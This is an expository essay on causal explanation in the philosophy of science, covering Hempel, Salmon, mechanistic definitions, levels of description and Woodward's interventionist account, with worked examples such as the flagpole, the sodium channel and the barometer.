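# Mechanisms, interventions and the right level of causal explanation

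## Causal explanation and the question of level

In the philosophy of science, a causal explanation describes what brought about an event or a regularity, or what it depends on. On the mechanistic account, explaining a phenomenon means describing its mechanism, the entities and activities organized so that together they produce it. On the interventionist account, it means showing how the phenomenon would change under an intervention, a manipulation that changes one variable and affects the outcome only through that variable. Both accounts need a way to decide how finely to describe the causes, because the same event usually has a molecular explanation, a cellular one and one about the whole organism.

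Philosophers of neuroscience use spatial memory as a standard example of a phenomenon with several levels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Levels of Organization in Biology* (2018) distinguishes four, which can be seen in a rat learning its way around a maze. At the top level, the rat finds the exit because it remembers the layout. One level down, the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, forms a map of the surroundings. At the third level, connections between hippocampal cells that fire together grow stronger, a process called long-term potentiation. At the bottom, molecules such as the NMDA receptor, a protein in the cell membrane, help strengthen these connections.

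All four descriptions can be true of the same rat on the same afternoon, so truth alone cannot make one of them the better explanation. In *Levels*, a lecture on the many uses of that word, the philosopher Jim Woodward argues that the right level depends on how the particular system behaves, and that investigators have to find it case by case. He considers it a mistake to always prefer the molecular description on the grounds that everything else depends on the molecules. Investigators still need to know what to look for, and the first detailed modern theory of explanation gave them little help. Its failures shaped the theories that followed.

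### Explanation as derivation from laws

Carl Hempel, who set out that theory from the 1940s onwards, held that an explanation is an argument whose conclusion describes the explanandum, the event or regularity to be explained. The premises must be true, the conclusion must follow from them, and at least one premise must be a law of nature without which the argument would fail. Hempel called this the deductive-nomological model, "nomological" meaning roughly "lawful". For example, an astronomer can explain the future position of Mars by deriving it from Newton's laws, the masses of Mars and the sun, and their present positions and velocities. Requiring a law rules out explanations based on coincidence. In an example of Hempel's that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* repeats, every member of a certain school board in 1964 happens to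 be bald. That does not explain why any one of them is bald, whereas the law that gases expand when heated at constant pressure does explain why a heated sample expanded.

Hempel reasoned that anyone who knew the laws and the circumstances would have expected the event, and that to see this is to understand why it happened. He extended the idea to statistical laws: if penicillin makes recovery from a streptococcus infection highly probable, it explains why a treated patient recovered. He kept the word "cause" out of his definition because, as an empiricist, he thought causation itself needed analysis, and he hoped to analyze it in terms of regularities. When Michael Scriven objected that "my knee hit the desk and caused the inkwell to tip over" explains the spill without citing any law, Hempel answered that anyone who says "caused" is tacitly claiming that a regularity links such knocks to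 such spills.

A flagpole and its shadow make trouble for this view. Suppose a pole of height h stands on level ground and the sun is at an angle θ above the horizon. Light travels in straight lines, so the length of the shadow is

s = h / tan θ.

With a 10-metre pole and the sun at 30 degrees, the shadow is about 17.3 metres long. The derivation meets all of Hempel's conditions and seems to explain the shadow. But we can also rearrange the equation as h = s tan θ and derive the height of the pole from the length of the shadow. The law is the same, the premises are still true and the argument is still valid, yet the shadow does not explain why the pole is 10 metres tall. An explanation of the height would have to include the reasons of whoever put the pole up.

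Wesley Salmon added a second kind of counterexample. Men who regularly take birth control pills do not become pregnant; John Jones is a man who regularly takes them; therefore John Jones does not become pregnant. The argument is sound, but the pills are irrelevant to why he does not become pregnant. This case matters more than the flagpole for the choice of level, because a molecular description of a rat in a maze contains an enormous number of true details, and Hempel's conditions do not identify which of them are similarly irrelevant.

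Philip Kitcher tried to defend the view that explanations are derivations without bringing causes back in. He proposed that a derivation explains if it belongs to the most unified system, the one that derives the most conclusions from the fewest and strictest patterns of argument. We already derive objects' dimensions from their origin and later history. Deriving dimensions from shadows would add a pattern without adding conclusions, and it could not replace the first pattern, since many objects cast no shadow. Deriving a flagpole's height from its shadow therefore does not explain the height. Barnes (1992) objected that Newtonian mechanics lets an astronomer derive the planets' future positions from their present ones, or their present positions from their future ones, with the same laws and the same sort of premises. The two patterns are equally unified, but we take only the forward derivation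 to explain. One could accept that fundamental physics does not distinguish between them, but Kitcher could not easily do so, because he had claimed to recover our ordinary judgments about cause and effect from unification.

### Salmon's causal processes

Salmon concluded more directly that the pole explains the shadow because it causes it, so he had to say what causation is. He first tried statistics, counting a factor C as relevant to an outcome B in a population A when P(B | A and C) differs from P(B | A). This correctly makes the pills irrelevant, since a man's probability of pregnancy is zero with or without them, but different causal arrangements can produce the same statistics. By 1984 he had turned to physical processes. He held that a causal process can carry a mark, as a baseball carries a scuff while it travels. A moving shadow cannot, because a distortion introduced at one point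 disappears unless someone keeps renewing it. Two processes interact when they meet and both remain changed afterwards, as when two cars collide. On this view, explaining an event means tracing either the processes and interactions that led to it or those that make it up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) illustrates the first with a virus that explains a disease, and the second with the brain regions, muscles and joints that explain reaching for something.

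The problem of irrelevant detail recurred in Salmon's account. Christopher Hitchcock pointed out in 1995 that a billiard ball struck by a cue carries away chalk as well as momentum. Both are marks in Salmon's sense, but only the momentum explains where the next ball goes. Salmon conceded in 1997 that causal processes alone do not capture explanatory relevance.

Suppose a mole of gas expands at constant temperature from volume V₁ to volume V₂, and we want to explain why its pressure settles at P₂. The ideal gas law gives a short answer, P₂ = P₁V₁/V₂. Salmon seems to have thought that this explains nothing, since in his view the individual molecules are causal processes and the gas as a whole is not. But there are about 6 × 10²³ molecules, and physicists do not trace them individually; in statistical mechanics they make assumptions about how the velocities are distributed. The Stanford Encyclopedia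 of Philosophy notes that even if somebody could trace every molecule, the result would still omit the relevant fact that a vast number of other trajectories would have led to the same final pressure. A defender of the molecular account can reply that the laws of mechanics allow us to calculate those other trajectories too. That seems right, but we would have to select the trajectories compatible with the initial pressure, volume and temperature, which are the coarse variables that the molecular account was supposed to do without.

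### Terms for coarse and fine descriptions

In this example, the explanandum is that the pressure settles at P₂. A variable is a feature of a system that can take at least two values, such as the volume of the gas. Woodward stresses that causal claims relate variables rather than things, so a container's having one volume rather than another makes a difference to the pressure, but the container as such causes nothing. A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. For the flagpole, arrows run from the height of the pole and the angle of the sun to the length of the shadow, and no arrow runs back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) observes that such graphs carry no information about where things are or how they are shaped. Descriptions of mechanisms normally include this information.

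Supervenience is one relation between a coarse description and a fine one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* says that properties of one kind supervene on properties of another when no two things can differ in the first without also differing in the second. Two samples of gas, for example, cannot differ in temperature without some difference in their molecules. Whether a property supervenes depends on which lower-level properties are considered. A perfect forger could copy an El Greco down to the last molecule of pigment, and the copy would still be a forgery, so being a genuine El Greco does not supervene on what the canvas is physically like. Supervenience is also a weak relation. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes it as a pattern in how properties vary together, and records the early worry that such a pattern may only indicate that one thing determines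 another, without being the determination.

Realization is meant to be more specific. A realization of a higher-level state is the particular lower-level state by which it obtains. For example, the positions and velocities of a gas's molecules at noon realize its pressure at noon. A state is multiply realizable when different lower-level states can realize it. Many molecular arrangements give the same pressure, and Woodward's example is a psychological state that corresponds to many brain states. Philosophers disagree about what realization consists in. The PhilPapers bibliography lists accounts in terms of functional roles, the parts of mechanisms, shared causal powers, and the relation between a general property and its specific forms, as between red and scarlet. The pressure of a gas is multiply realizable on any of these accounts.

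### Four things called "level"

Researchers use "level" to mean quite different things. Craver's *Levels* (2015) mentions about a dozen uses and suggests asking three questions about each: what kind of item is ranked, what puts one item above another, and what puts two items at the same level. Four of the uses matter for explanation.

The simplest way to define levels is by size. Puffins and porcupines are then at roughly the same level, and hydrogen and oxygen atoms are at a much lower one. William Wimsatt conjectured that regularities cluster around certain sizes, so that a graph of predictability against scale would peak at, say, molecules and cells. If he is right, size would be a useful guide to where explanations lie. *Size levels*, a section of Craver's paper, treats the conjecture as an empirical hypothesis that has not yet been tested.

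Ranking things by part and whole differs from ranking them by size. A grain of sand is far bigger than a receptor in a rat's brain, but neither is at a higher level, because neither is part of the other. In 1958 Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam arranged all of nature in six part-whole layers: elementary particles, atoms, molecules, cells, multicellular organisms and social groups. Everything in one layer was composed of things from the layer below. Some things do not fit these layers. Blood is nominally a tissue, but some of its direct parts, such as water and vitamins, are molecules rather than cells. A blue whale and a yeast cell are both organisms, but the whale's parts include organs and the yeast cell's include mitochondria. Craver and William Bechtel therefore rank parts and wholes only within a single mechanism, not in layers that span all of nature.

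Variables can be ranked by how coarsely they describe a system. A variable X is coarser than a variable Y when X = f(Y) for some many-to-one function f, which means that the value of Y fixes the value of X and several values of Y give the same value of X. Pressure, for example, is coarser than the full list of molecular positions and velocities. This relation differs from that of part to whole, though people easily confuse the two. A part and a whole are two objects, while on most accounts of realization the same object has both the realized and the realizing property. A gas has both a pressure and a molecular arrangement, but each of its molecules is a different object from the gas.

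Finally, people use "the psychological level" or "the biological level" to mean whatever psychologists or biologists study. Oppenheim and Putnam expected the sciences to line up with their layers of parts and wholes, but the match is poor. Neuroscientists study everything from ions to the behaviour of whole animals, and economists, ecologists and epidemiologists all study populations. Ordering the sciences by the size of what they study does not work either, because astrophysicists study much larger things than economists do, and it would be odd to call astrophysics the higher science for that reason.

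Mixing these senses of level creates puzzles. Woodward's example is the effect of stressful environments on gene expression. We think of stress as higher than genes in the part-whole sense, because it involves whole organisms. If we also assume that things interact mostly with others at their own level, the influence of stress on genes seems mysterious and in need of a special explanation. The interventionist account removes the mystery, because it counts stress as a cause of gene expression if changing the stress would change the expression, whatever their levels.

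What belongs to a mechanism, and how an experimenter could show this, are questions about parts and wholes. Four other questions are about coarseness: whether a cause fits its effect, whether inventing a suitable variable makes that fit too easy to achieve, when lower-level detail makes no further difference, and whether a simple causal model agrees with a detailed one. The dispute over how much detail a mechanistic explanation needs involves both senses of level, since an explanation can leave out the parts of a component or describe the component in more general terms. The interventionist definition of causation uses neither sense. Size and academic discipline don't settle any of these questions, though they often suggest where to look first.

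### Artificial neural networks

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another, such as the pixels of a photograph into a score for each of a thousand labels. It consists of units in successive layers. In the simplest design, each unit multiplies each number x₁, …, xₙ from the previous layer by a weight, which sets the strength of that connection. It then adds the results together with a constant b and applies a simple fixed function f, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The result, a = f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b), is the unit's activation, which the next layer takes as input. The weights usually start out random. A training procedure compares the network's output on an example with the desired output, works out which direction to move each weight to reduce the error, and shifts it slightly that way. It repeats this many thousands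 or millions of times. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, while the activations change with every input.

Researchers can describe such a network in at least four ways. Suppose it has learned to add two-digit numbers. One description lists its weights and the layout of its layers, which together fix its answer to every sum. A second lists which sums make each unit active. A third describes patterns across units, where the size of the first number might correspond to a combination of activations rather than to any single unit. A fourth gives the algorithm, which might be to add the last digits, carry if necessary and then add the first digits. The units are parts of the network, so the relation of part to whole applies to them. The patterns and the algorithm are coarser descriptions of what the same units do, and they are multiply realizable. For example, swapping two units within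 a layer, along with all their connections, changes the list of weights but none of the answers. Retraining the network from a different random start will almost certainly produce different weights, even if it adds just as well, and researchers could not tell from its correct answers alone whether it still carries.

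## What a mechanism is

Later philosophers kept Salmon's idea that explaining an event means tracing what produced it, but they took most of their examples from biology rather than physics. In *Thinking about Mechanisms*, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) gave one of the most cited definitions. They define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from set-up conditions, in which the mechanism starts, to termination conditions, in which it finishes. They meant the definition for molecular biology and neurobiology, and left open whether it suits other sciences.

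An entity is a thing that does something, such as a cell, a protein or an ion. An activity is something an entity does that produces change, and its name is usually a verb, such as "bind", "open" or "repel". Entities need the right properties for their activities. For example, a neurotransmitter, a molecule that carries signals between nerve cells, binds to a receptor because of the shapes and electric charges of the two molecules.

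Organization covers where the entities are, how they are shaped and which way they face, and the order, rate and duration of their activities. Two neurons must be close together for neurotransmitter to diffuse from one to the other. By contrast, the weight of a heap of sand is the sum of the weights of its grains, so their arrangement does not help to explain it.

The set-up conditions are an idealized snapshot of the entities and their surroundings, including temperature and acidity. Machamer and colleagues avoid the word "input" because most of the set-up, such as the shape of a protein, is part of the mechanism rather than something that goes into it. The termination conditions are an endpoint that investigators single out, such as an equilibrium or a finished product. Machamer and colleagues call a mechanism "regular" if it works always or for the most part in the same way under the same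 conditions.

Productive continuity means that each stage produces the next without a gap. In a diagram A → B → C, each arrow stands for an activity, and a step is not explained until we can say which activity it is. The biochemist Paul Zamecnik's 1953 diagram of protein synthesis showed where cells make proteins and where the energy comes from, but it had no step that put the amino acids, the building blocks of a protein, in order. In 1954 James Watson suggested that RNA has holes of different shapes into which different amino acids fit. Biologists soon found that the RNA in ribosomes, where cells assemble proteins, is very similar across species, so its holes were unlikely to differ enough to produce such different proteins. The activity that orders the amino acids turned out to be hydrogen bonding, a weak attraction between messenger RNA, which is a copy of the DNA, and the transfer RNAs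 that deliver the amino acids. Watson had filled the gap with an activity that could have ordered the amino acids, which shows that a description can be continuous and intelligible but false.

### How a neuron depolarizes

The fluid inside a resting neuron is about 70 millivolts more negative than the fluid outside (−70 mV). Depolarization makes the inside more positive, bringing it to roughly +50 mV at its peak. Machamer and colleagues describe how depolarization happens at the end of a nerve fibre, as the first stage in passing a signal to the next cell.

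In the set-up conditions, positively charged sodium ions are more concentrated outside the cell than inside. A protein called a sodium channel spans the membrane and is closed. One stretch of it, the voltage gate, is shaped like a corkscrew and carries evenly spaced positive charges. Another, the pore lining, is a hairpin turn with its own pattern of charges. A depolarization is already spreading along the fibre towards the channel, and four steps follow.

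| Step | Entities | Activity | What makes it possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Positive charges inside the membrane; the voltage gate | Repelling | Both are positively charged |
| 2 | The voltage gate | Rotating, which opens a pore | Its corkscrew shape and its position in the protein |
| 3 | The pore lining | Moving into the pore | The protein has changed shape |
| 4 | Sodium ions | Diffusing and being attracted into the cell | The difference in concentration and voltage; the lining's charges, which make the pore selective for sodium |

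The process ends with more sodium inside the cell and a higher voltage. Dividing it into steps is a convenience, since the gate turns continuously as the charge builds up. Some items in the description are neither entities nor activities. Voltage and concentration are properties, the position of the gate in the membrane is part of the organization, and a suitable temperature is an enabling condition. Machamer and colleagues don't always keep entities and activities distinct, as when they write that the spreading depolarization repels the gate. A depolarization is a change, so strictly speaking the positive charges repel the gate.

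### Whether activities are something extra

Machamer and colleagues call their view a dualism because they hold that activities exist in addition to entities and their properties. Their opponents think talk of activities is shorthand for entities having and changing properties.

Such an opponent might say that the channel simply has a capacity to open. Machamer and colleagues answer that we can identify a capacity only through the activity. Nobody knows that aspirin has the capacity to relieve headaches without knowing that it relieves them. That is true, but it concerns how we learn about capacities. We also learn about electrons from the tracks they leave in detectors, and it does not follow that electrons consist of tracks. Illari and Williamson (2013), in *In Defence of Activities*, make the stronger point that a capacity is always a capacity to do something, so the concept of the doing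 comes first. Piccinini (2017), in *Activities are Manifestations of Causal Powers*, holds that an activity is just what occurs when an entity's powers meet the partners they need. Psillos and Ioannidis (2019), in *Mechanistic Causation*, similarly point out that water can dissolve salt but not iron, and that this depends on what kinds of things water, salt and iron are. These claims are compatible, because we may need the word "dissolve" to say which power water has even if dissolving is nothing more than the exercise of that power.

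Machamer and colleagues also argue that a list of successive states leaves out how one state produces the next. A record that the gate pointed one way and then another, for example, doesn't include the repulsion that turned it. Psillos and Ioannidis test this claim on chemical bonds. Two atoms share electrons because of how many outer electrons each has and how strongly each attracts them. Psillos and Ioannidis think that once we have described these events, properties and relations, there is no separate activity of bonding left to add. We can describe the gate in the same way, by saying that it is positively charged, that the inside of the membrane has become more positive, and that like charges repel. But this description still uses the word "repel", so an opponent of activities has to treat repulsion as a lawful relation between charged bodies. The argument therefore depends on whether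 laws can replace activities.

Machamer and colleagues think that they cannot, partly because universal laws have few applications in biology. Ohm's law, which relates current to voltage, describes some aspects of neurotransmission, but they know of no law that describes how proteins bind to regions of DNA. Their own main example is less favourable to them. As the inside of the cell becomes positive, it starts to repel sodium, and the net flow stops when this repulsion balances the diffusion. The Nernst equation, which follows from thermodynamics, gives the voltage at which that happens:

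E = (RT/F) ln(sodium concentration outside / sodium concentration inside).

R is the gas constant, T the absolute temperature and F the charge on a mole of protons. At 20 °C, RT/F is about 25 mV. If sodium is nine times as concentrated outside the cell as inside, E is about 25 × ln 9, or +55 mV. Sodium entry alone cannot raise the voltage above this, which helps to explain why the peak is near +50 mV. The four steps do not include this number. Machamer and colleagues could reply that the equation only describes how two activities balance. They would then be defending the existence of activities, but also conceding that a general law is part of the explanation.

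Their other reason is that activities already support claims about what would have happened, which is what philosophers wanted laws for. For instance, if one base in the DNA were different and protein synthesis went on as usual, the protein might bind more tightly. Psillos and Ioannidis object that the actual sequence of events cannot by itself make such a claim true. Suppose a ball breaks a window while a canary sings nearby. The sound waves also strike the glass, so they are part of what actually happened. To say that the window would have broken without them, we have to consider a case in which the bird is silent, and Psillos and Ioannidis hold that a causal law determines what happens in that case.

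Illari and Williamson offer a different argument against laws. They argue that biologists explain a phenomenon by looking at a limited region, such as a patch of membrane, whereas laws are facts about the whole universe. Psillos and Ioannidis reply that the parts of a mechanism can be local even if general laws govern their interactions. Seventeenth-century mechanical philosophers combined local parts and general laws without difficulty. This reply seems right, and it means that accepting the dualism is optional. Both sides can accept the same four steps for the sodium channel, and both need verbs to describe them.

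### Rival definitions

In 1996 Stuart Glennan defined a mechanism for a behaviour as a complex system whose parts produce that behaviour by interacting according to direct causal laws. If Machamer and colleagues are right that no law covers a protein's binding to DNA, this definition excludes a mechanism that theirs includes. In 2002 Glennan replaced the laws with "direct, invariant, change-relating generalizations". A generalization can be invariant over a range of conditions without being universal, so this change removes most of the disagreement about this case.

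The two accounts still differ about parts. Glennan required that researchers could, in principle, take a part out of the mechanism and study its properties elsewhere. They can do this with a sodium channel, but some molecules in a cell exist only briefly during a reaction and would fall apart outside it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Glennan's requirement may be too strong for such parts. Machamer and colleagues can include them because their account requires only that an entity engage in an activity.

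In 2005 William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen defined a mechanism as a structure that performs a function by virtue of its parts, their operations and their organization. The greenhouse effect is a hard case for this definition. Sunlight passes through the atmosphere and warms the Earth, the Earth gives off infrared radiation, and gases such as carbon dioxide absorb that radiation and trap heat. This process has entities, activities, organization and regularity, so it counts as a mechanism for Machamer and colleagues. It meets Bechtel and Abrahamsen's definition if a function is any contribution to what a larger system does, but not if a function is what something is for, because the atmosphere is not there in order to trap heat. Ioannidis and Psillos, in *Mechanisms, counterfactuals and laws*, distinguish "mechanisms-for", systems that function so as to produce a certain behaviour, from "mechanisms-of",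 which underlie a causal process. The greenhouse effect clearly fits the second description.

In 2012, Illari and Williamson proposed a broader definition, on which a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of entities and activities organized so that they are responsible for it. In their later paper, they explain that body temperature was one reason they dropped the reference to change. The body stays at about 37 °C while the weather varies, so the phenomenon is a constant temperature rather than a change. Machamer and colleagues could say that each correction, such as sweating on a hot day, is a change that ends in equilibrium, which they accept as a termination condition. That explains why the temperature returns to 37 °C after a disturbance. To explain why it stays there all year, they would have to describe the whole set of corrections and what triggers them, and the result of that larger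 mechanism is not a change.

Glennan later adopted a similar "minimal" definition, and many other philosophers have followed. It covers all the cases above but is less specific about each of them. "Responsible for" can mean that a mechanism leads to a phenomenon or makes it up, which are Salmon's two cases, or that it maintains the phenomenon, as with body temperature. Anyone who uses the definition has to specify which they mean.

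### The charge that "activity" explains nothing

Psillos complained in 2004 that defenders of activities do not say what an activity is or how it differs from a mere correlation. Machamer and James Bogen replied that no general definition is needed, because the sciences discover particular activities and describe their features. They followed Elizabeth Anscombe, who had noted that "cause" is a very general word that gets its content from more specific ones such as "scrape", "push" and "burn".

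Machamer and colleagues tell activities apart by criteria such as their location, rate, duration, direction and energy requirements, and whether they work by contact or at a distance. These criteria help to distinguish repelling from rotating, but they don't clearly distinguish activities from everything else. Salmon's moving shadow also has a location, rate, duration and direction, and we can exclude it only if we already know which changes are productive.

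Glennan answers that an activity is productive because of a mechanism at a lower level. The channel opens, for example, because charges inside it push on one another. Psillos and Ioannidis object that this explains one kind of production by citing others, so we never learn what production is, however far down we go. The objection is sound if Glennan's answer is meant as a definition. It is less damaging if the answer is meant as advice to a biologist, because a biologist who wants to know how the channel opens does learn something from hearing about the charges.

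Persson's *Mechanism-as-activity and the threat of polygenic effects* raises a problem about causes that contribute at the same time. In the sodium channel, for example, sodium keeps entering the cell after the inside becomes positive, because diffusion is stronger than the electrical repulsion. If activities are what produce change, the repulsion should produce some change too, and the natural answer is that it slows the inflow. But "slows" compares the actual inflow with what it would have been without the repulsion, so it describes the activity by the difference it makes.

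Kalewold (2024), in *The hybrid account of activities*, builds this comparison into the definition. He counts causally productive activities as robust difference-makers to the next stage of a mechanism. The rotation of the voltage gate qualifies because it makes a difference to whether the pore opens. The moving shadow does not qualify because, as Salmon noted, a change made to it at one point does not last. This is a better answer to Psillos than leaving the word undefined, but it makes activities much less independent than they were supposed to be, since we now need an account of difference-making to identify them.

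### Mechanisms that work once or rarely

The regularity requirement has attracted as much criticism as activities have. Bogen and Glennan accept that a sequence that happens only once can be called a mechanism, as when a historian describes the mechanism that led to the First World War. Holly Andersen defends the view that mechanisms must recur, but that view needs a cut-off for how often they must do so, and any cut-off looks arbitrary.

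The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests reading the requirement as the claim that the mechanism would probably produce the same result if all the conditions were the same. A mechanism that has run only once can meet this requirement. The outbreak of the war might count if the same alliances, mobilization plans and decisions would probably have led to war again.

This reading still excludes mechanisms that usually fail. Robert Skipper and Roberta Millstein raised this objection using natural selection. Stephen Jay Gould had argued that the history of life would turn out differently if we could rewind it and let it run again. If he was right, natural selection would not be a mechanism on the 2000 definition. A similar problem arises close to Machamer and colleagues' own example. At many synapses in the brain, an arriving signal usually fails to release any neurotransmitter. Neuroscientists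 still describe the release as a mechanism, and it seems wrong to say that it becomes one only when it works more than half the time.

At some synapses, the failures may have hidden causes, such as a shortage of neurotransmitter ready for release, and the result would be regular if all the conditions were fixed. But that is an empirical claim, and a definition of mechanism should not depend on it. Beate Krickel proposed reversing the requirement, so that it is enough for the mechanism to have typically been at work when the phenomenon occurs. An unreliable synapse meets this requirement because transmission across it typically involves a release of neurotransmitter, even though most signals release none. The requirement works less well when several mechanisms can produce the same result. A rat might find the exit of a maze by remembering the layout on some days and by following a scent on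 others, and neither mechanism has to be at work in most of its successes. We could avoid this by describing the phenomenon more narrowly, as finding the exit by memory, but that would put part of the mechanism into the description of what it explains.

Illari and Williamson's definition and Glennan's minimal one both leave out regularity. This seems the better choice, because how something works is a different question from how often it works. But regularity is also evidence that the stages are causally connected, since coincidence becomes an unlikely explanation when the same stages follow one another a thousand times. When a sequence has happened only once, an investigator needs another way to tell whether an earlier stage produced a later one or merely came before it.

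## Causation as what changes under intervention

Experimenters usually find out whether one event produced a later one by changing the first and seeing whether the second changes too. In *Mechanisms revisited*, Woodward (2011) bases a definition of causation on this practice. In the simplest case, a variable X causes a variable Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change the value of Y or the probabilities of its values.

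The definition applies to kinds of events, such as taking a drug and recovering, rather than to one patient's recovery. X counts as a cause of Y if even one change in X, in one set of circumstances, would change Y. To know how much Y would change, and in which circumstances, a scientist needs a more specific claim, such as an equation that gives Y as a function of X and other variables.

### What counts as an intervention

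Some ways of changing X are poor tests of whether it causes Y. When the air pressure in a region falls, barometers there read low and storms follow. Suppose air pressure is the only cause of both. The readings then predict storms without causing them, and if we change a reading in the wrong way, a storm may follow even though the reading didn't cause it. To rule out such changes, Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003), quoted in Gijsbers's *Explanation and determination* (2011), sets four requirements for an intervention on X with respect to Y.

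| Requirement | A way of changing the barometer that fails it |
|---|---|
| It changes X | Tapping the glass without moving the needle |
| While it lasts, X stops depending on its usual causes | Pressing the needle so lightly that it still rises and falls with the air pressure |
| It affects Y, if at all, only through X | Lowering the air pressure over the whole region, which moves the needle and also brings a storm |
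| It is statistically independent of causes of Y that act by other routes | Checking the air pressure every morning and fixing the needle at "low" whenever the pressure is low |

A medical trial can also go wrong by affecting the outcome through a route that bypasses the drug, as when patients recover because getting a pill makes them hopeful. But if the drug works by killing a bacterium, the trial can change the number of bacteria too. This doesn't make the trial invalid, because the bacteria are on the route from the drug to recovery.

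Peter Menzies and Huw Price proposed in 1993 that A causes B if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. But a person could check the air pressure every morning and freely set a barometer's needle to match. Storms would follow the low readings even though setting the needle does not affect the weather. This is a problem for the theory because the manipulation has to be independent of the air pressure, and the agent's freedom does not guarantee that.

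Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, describes a better experiment. A random number generator picks "high" or "low", and the experimenter moves the needle there and drives a nail through it. Suppose that the air pressure is low on three days in ten and that storms come on exactly those days. When an untouched barometer reads low, a storm is certain:

P(storm | low) = 1.

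When the experimenter nails the needle at "low" on randomly chosen days, storms are no more common than usual:

P(storm | do(low)) = 0.3 = P(storm).

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the "do" operator to mark a value that an intervention has set rather than one that was only observed. A barometer's reading is correlated with storms, but the correlation disappears when an intervention sets the needle, so the reading does not cause storms.

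An experiment can be useful without meeting all four requirements. If researchers give extra money to randomly chosen people, for example, those people's incomes still depend partly on their jobs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes work by Frederick Eberhardt and Richard Scheines on what researchers can learn from such "soft" interventions.

### Explanations as answers to what-if questions

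On Woodward's account, an explanation shows how the explanandum would have been different if its causes had been different. Woodward (2002), in *What Is a Mechanism?*, uses the example of a block of mass m sliding down a plane tilted at an angle φ. Gravity pulls the block along the plane with a force mg sin φ, and the block presses against the plane with a force N = mg cos φ. Friction opposes the motion with a force F = μN, where the coefficient μ depends on the two surfaces. Dividing the net force by the mass gives the acceleration:

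a = g sin φ − μg cos φ.

With a slope of 30 degrees, μ = 0.2 and g = 9.8 m/s², the acceleration is 4.9 − 1.7 = 3.2 m/s². Hempel wanted an explanation to show that this figure was to be expected, and the equation does that. But we can also use it to calculate that the acceleration would have been 4.8 m/s² on a slope of 40 degrees, about 4.1 m/s² if grease had halved μ, and unchanged if the mass had doubled.

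Mass is an awkward case because a heavier block experiences a larger net force but is also harder to accelerate, and the two effects cancel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy handles such cases by distinguishing total causes from direct ones. X is a total cause of Y if some intervention on X alone would change Y. X is a direct cause of Y if changing X would change Y while other interventions hold all other variables fixed. Mass is not a total cause of the block's acceleration, but it is a direct cause in a model that includes the net force, because if someone kept that force constant with a rope, doubling the mass would halve the acceleration. Gijsbers points out that whether X is a direct cause therefore depends on which variables we include.

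The same test deals with the counterexamples to Hempel. If John Jones stopped taking birth control pills, he still would not become pregnant, so the pills do not explain why he is not pregnant. If we shortened a flagpole's shadow by shining a lamp on it, the pole would stay the same height, so the shadow's length does not explain the pole's height.

### Why limited generalizations can explain

The friction equation F = μN hardly counts as a law, because it is only approximate, breaks down when N is very large, and has a coefficient μ that changes when the surface is greased or sanded. Woodward thinks it is still explanatory because it is invariant under some interventions, meaning that changing N within a certain range changes the friction as the equation predicts. Requiring invariance under all interventions would rule out almost every generalization about springs, gears or genes.

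However, the interventions must change the variables in the generalization itself. Suppose that all the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on 8 January 1999 were dimes. As Woodward notes, this would have stayed true if Mars had been somewhere else or China had had a different leader. But a penny put in the pocket would not have become a dime. Even accidental generalizations stay true under many changes in their surroundings, so that kind of stability cannot show that a generalization explains anything.

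Some laws also fail the test. For example, the law that no material object can accelerate from below the speed of light to above it does not describe how changing one variable would change another. Woodward concludes that being a law is neither necessary nor sufficient for a generalization to explain. This weakens one argument for activities. Machamer and colleagues were right that biology has few universal laws, but it does not follow that activities must take their place, since limited generalizations may provide the explanations instead.

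Gijsbers compares two generalizations about balls that do not bounce. The first covers a particular pair of equal mass, which come to rest after colliding if their velocities were equal and opposite. The second covers any pair and requires equal and opposite momenta, so it also applies when a 2-kilogram ball moving at 3 m/s collides head-on with a 3-kilogram ball moving at 2 m/s. On this account, the second explains better because we can use it to answer more what-if questions. How widely a relation holds can also be a reason to choose one level of explanation over another, but a relation needs only a little invariance to explain something.

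### The charge of circularity

An intervention on X must cause a change in X without causing a change in Y by another route. Woodward therefore defines causation in terms of causation. He accepts that this rules out reducing causation to entirely non-causal terms, but he doubts that any such reduction is possible. According to Gijsbers, Woodward doubts this partly because different causal structures can produce the same correlations. For example, if three variables are correlated, the first may cause the other two, or the second may cause the first, which then causes the third.

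Woodward also argues that the circle is harmless, because we can tell whether something is an intervention on X with respect to Y without knowing whether X causes Y. In the barometer experiment, we need to know that the random number generator is independent of the air pressure and does not affect the weather, but not whether barometer readings affect storms, which is what the experiment tests. If we had to know that in advance, we could never learn about causes from experiments. Pearl's definition is more vulnerable to the charge of circularity. He requires an intervention on X to leave every other mechanism in the system intact, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this seems to include any mechanism connecting X to Y.

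Henk de Regt objected in 2004 that Woodward's reply works for a theory of how we test causal claims but not for a theory of what they mean. Woodward cannot settle for a theory of testing, because he holds that a cause of Y just is something whose manipulation would change Y. Clark Glymour similarly objected that every use of the definition requires some earlier causal knowledge, so nobody could start from it. Gijsbers suggests that we start from our own experience of acting, which supplies the first examples of causation, and that Woodward's requirements then extend the concept to cases where nobody acts.

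This is a plausible story about how we acquire the concept of causation, though the definition is still circular. De Regt seems right that someone with no idea of causation could not get one from Woodward's definition. But a scientist choosing between a molecular and a cellular explanation already has the concept and needs a way to tell which variables it applies to.

### Interventions nobody could perform

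The moon's gravity causes the tides, but nobody can change the moon's gravity. None of the four requirements calls for a human to intervene, so a natural process can meet them, but perhaps none could in this case. A planet massive enough to shift the moon would also pull on the oceans, and so affect the tides by another route.

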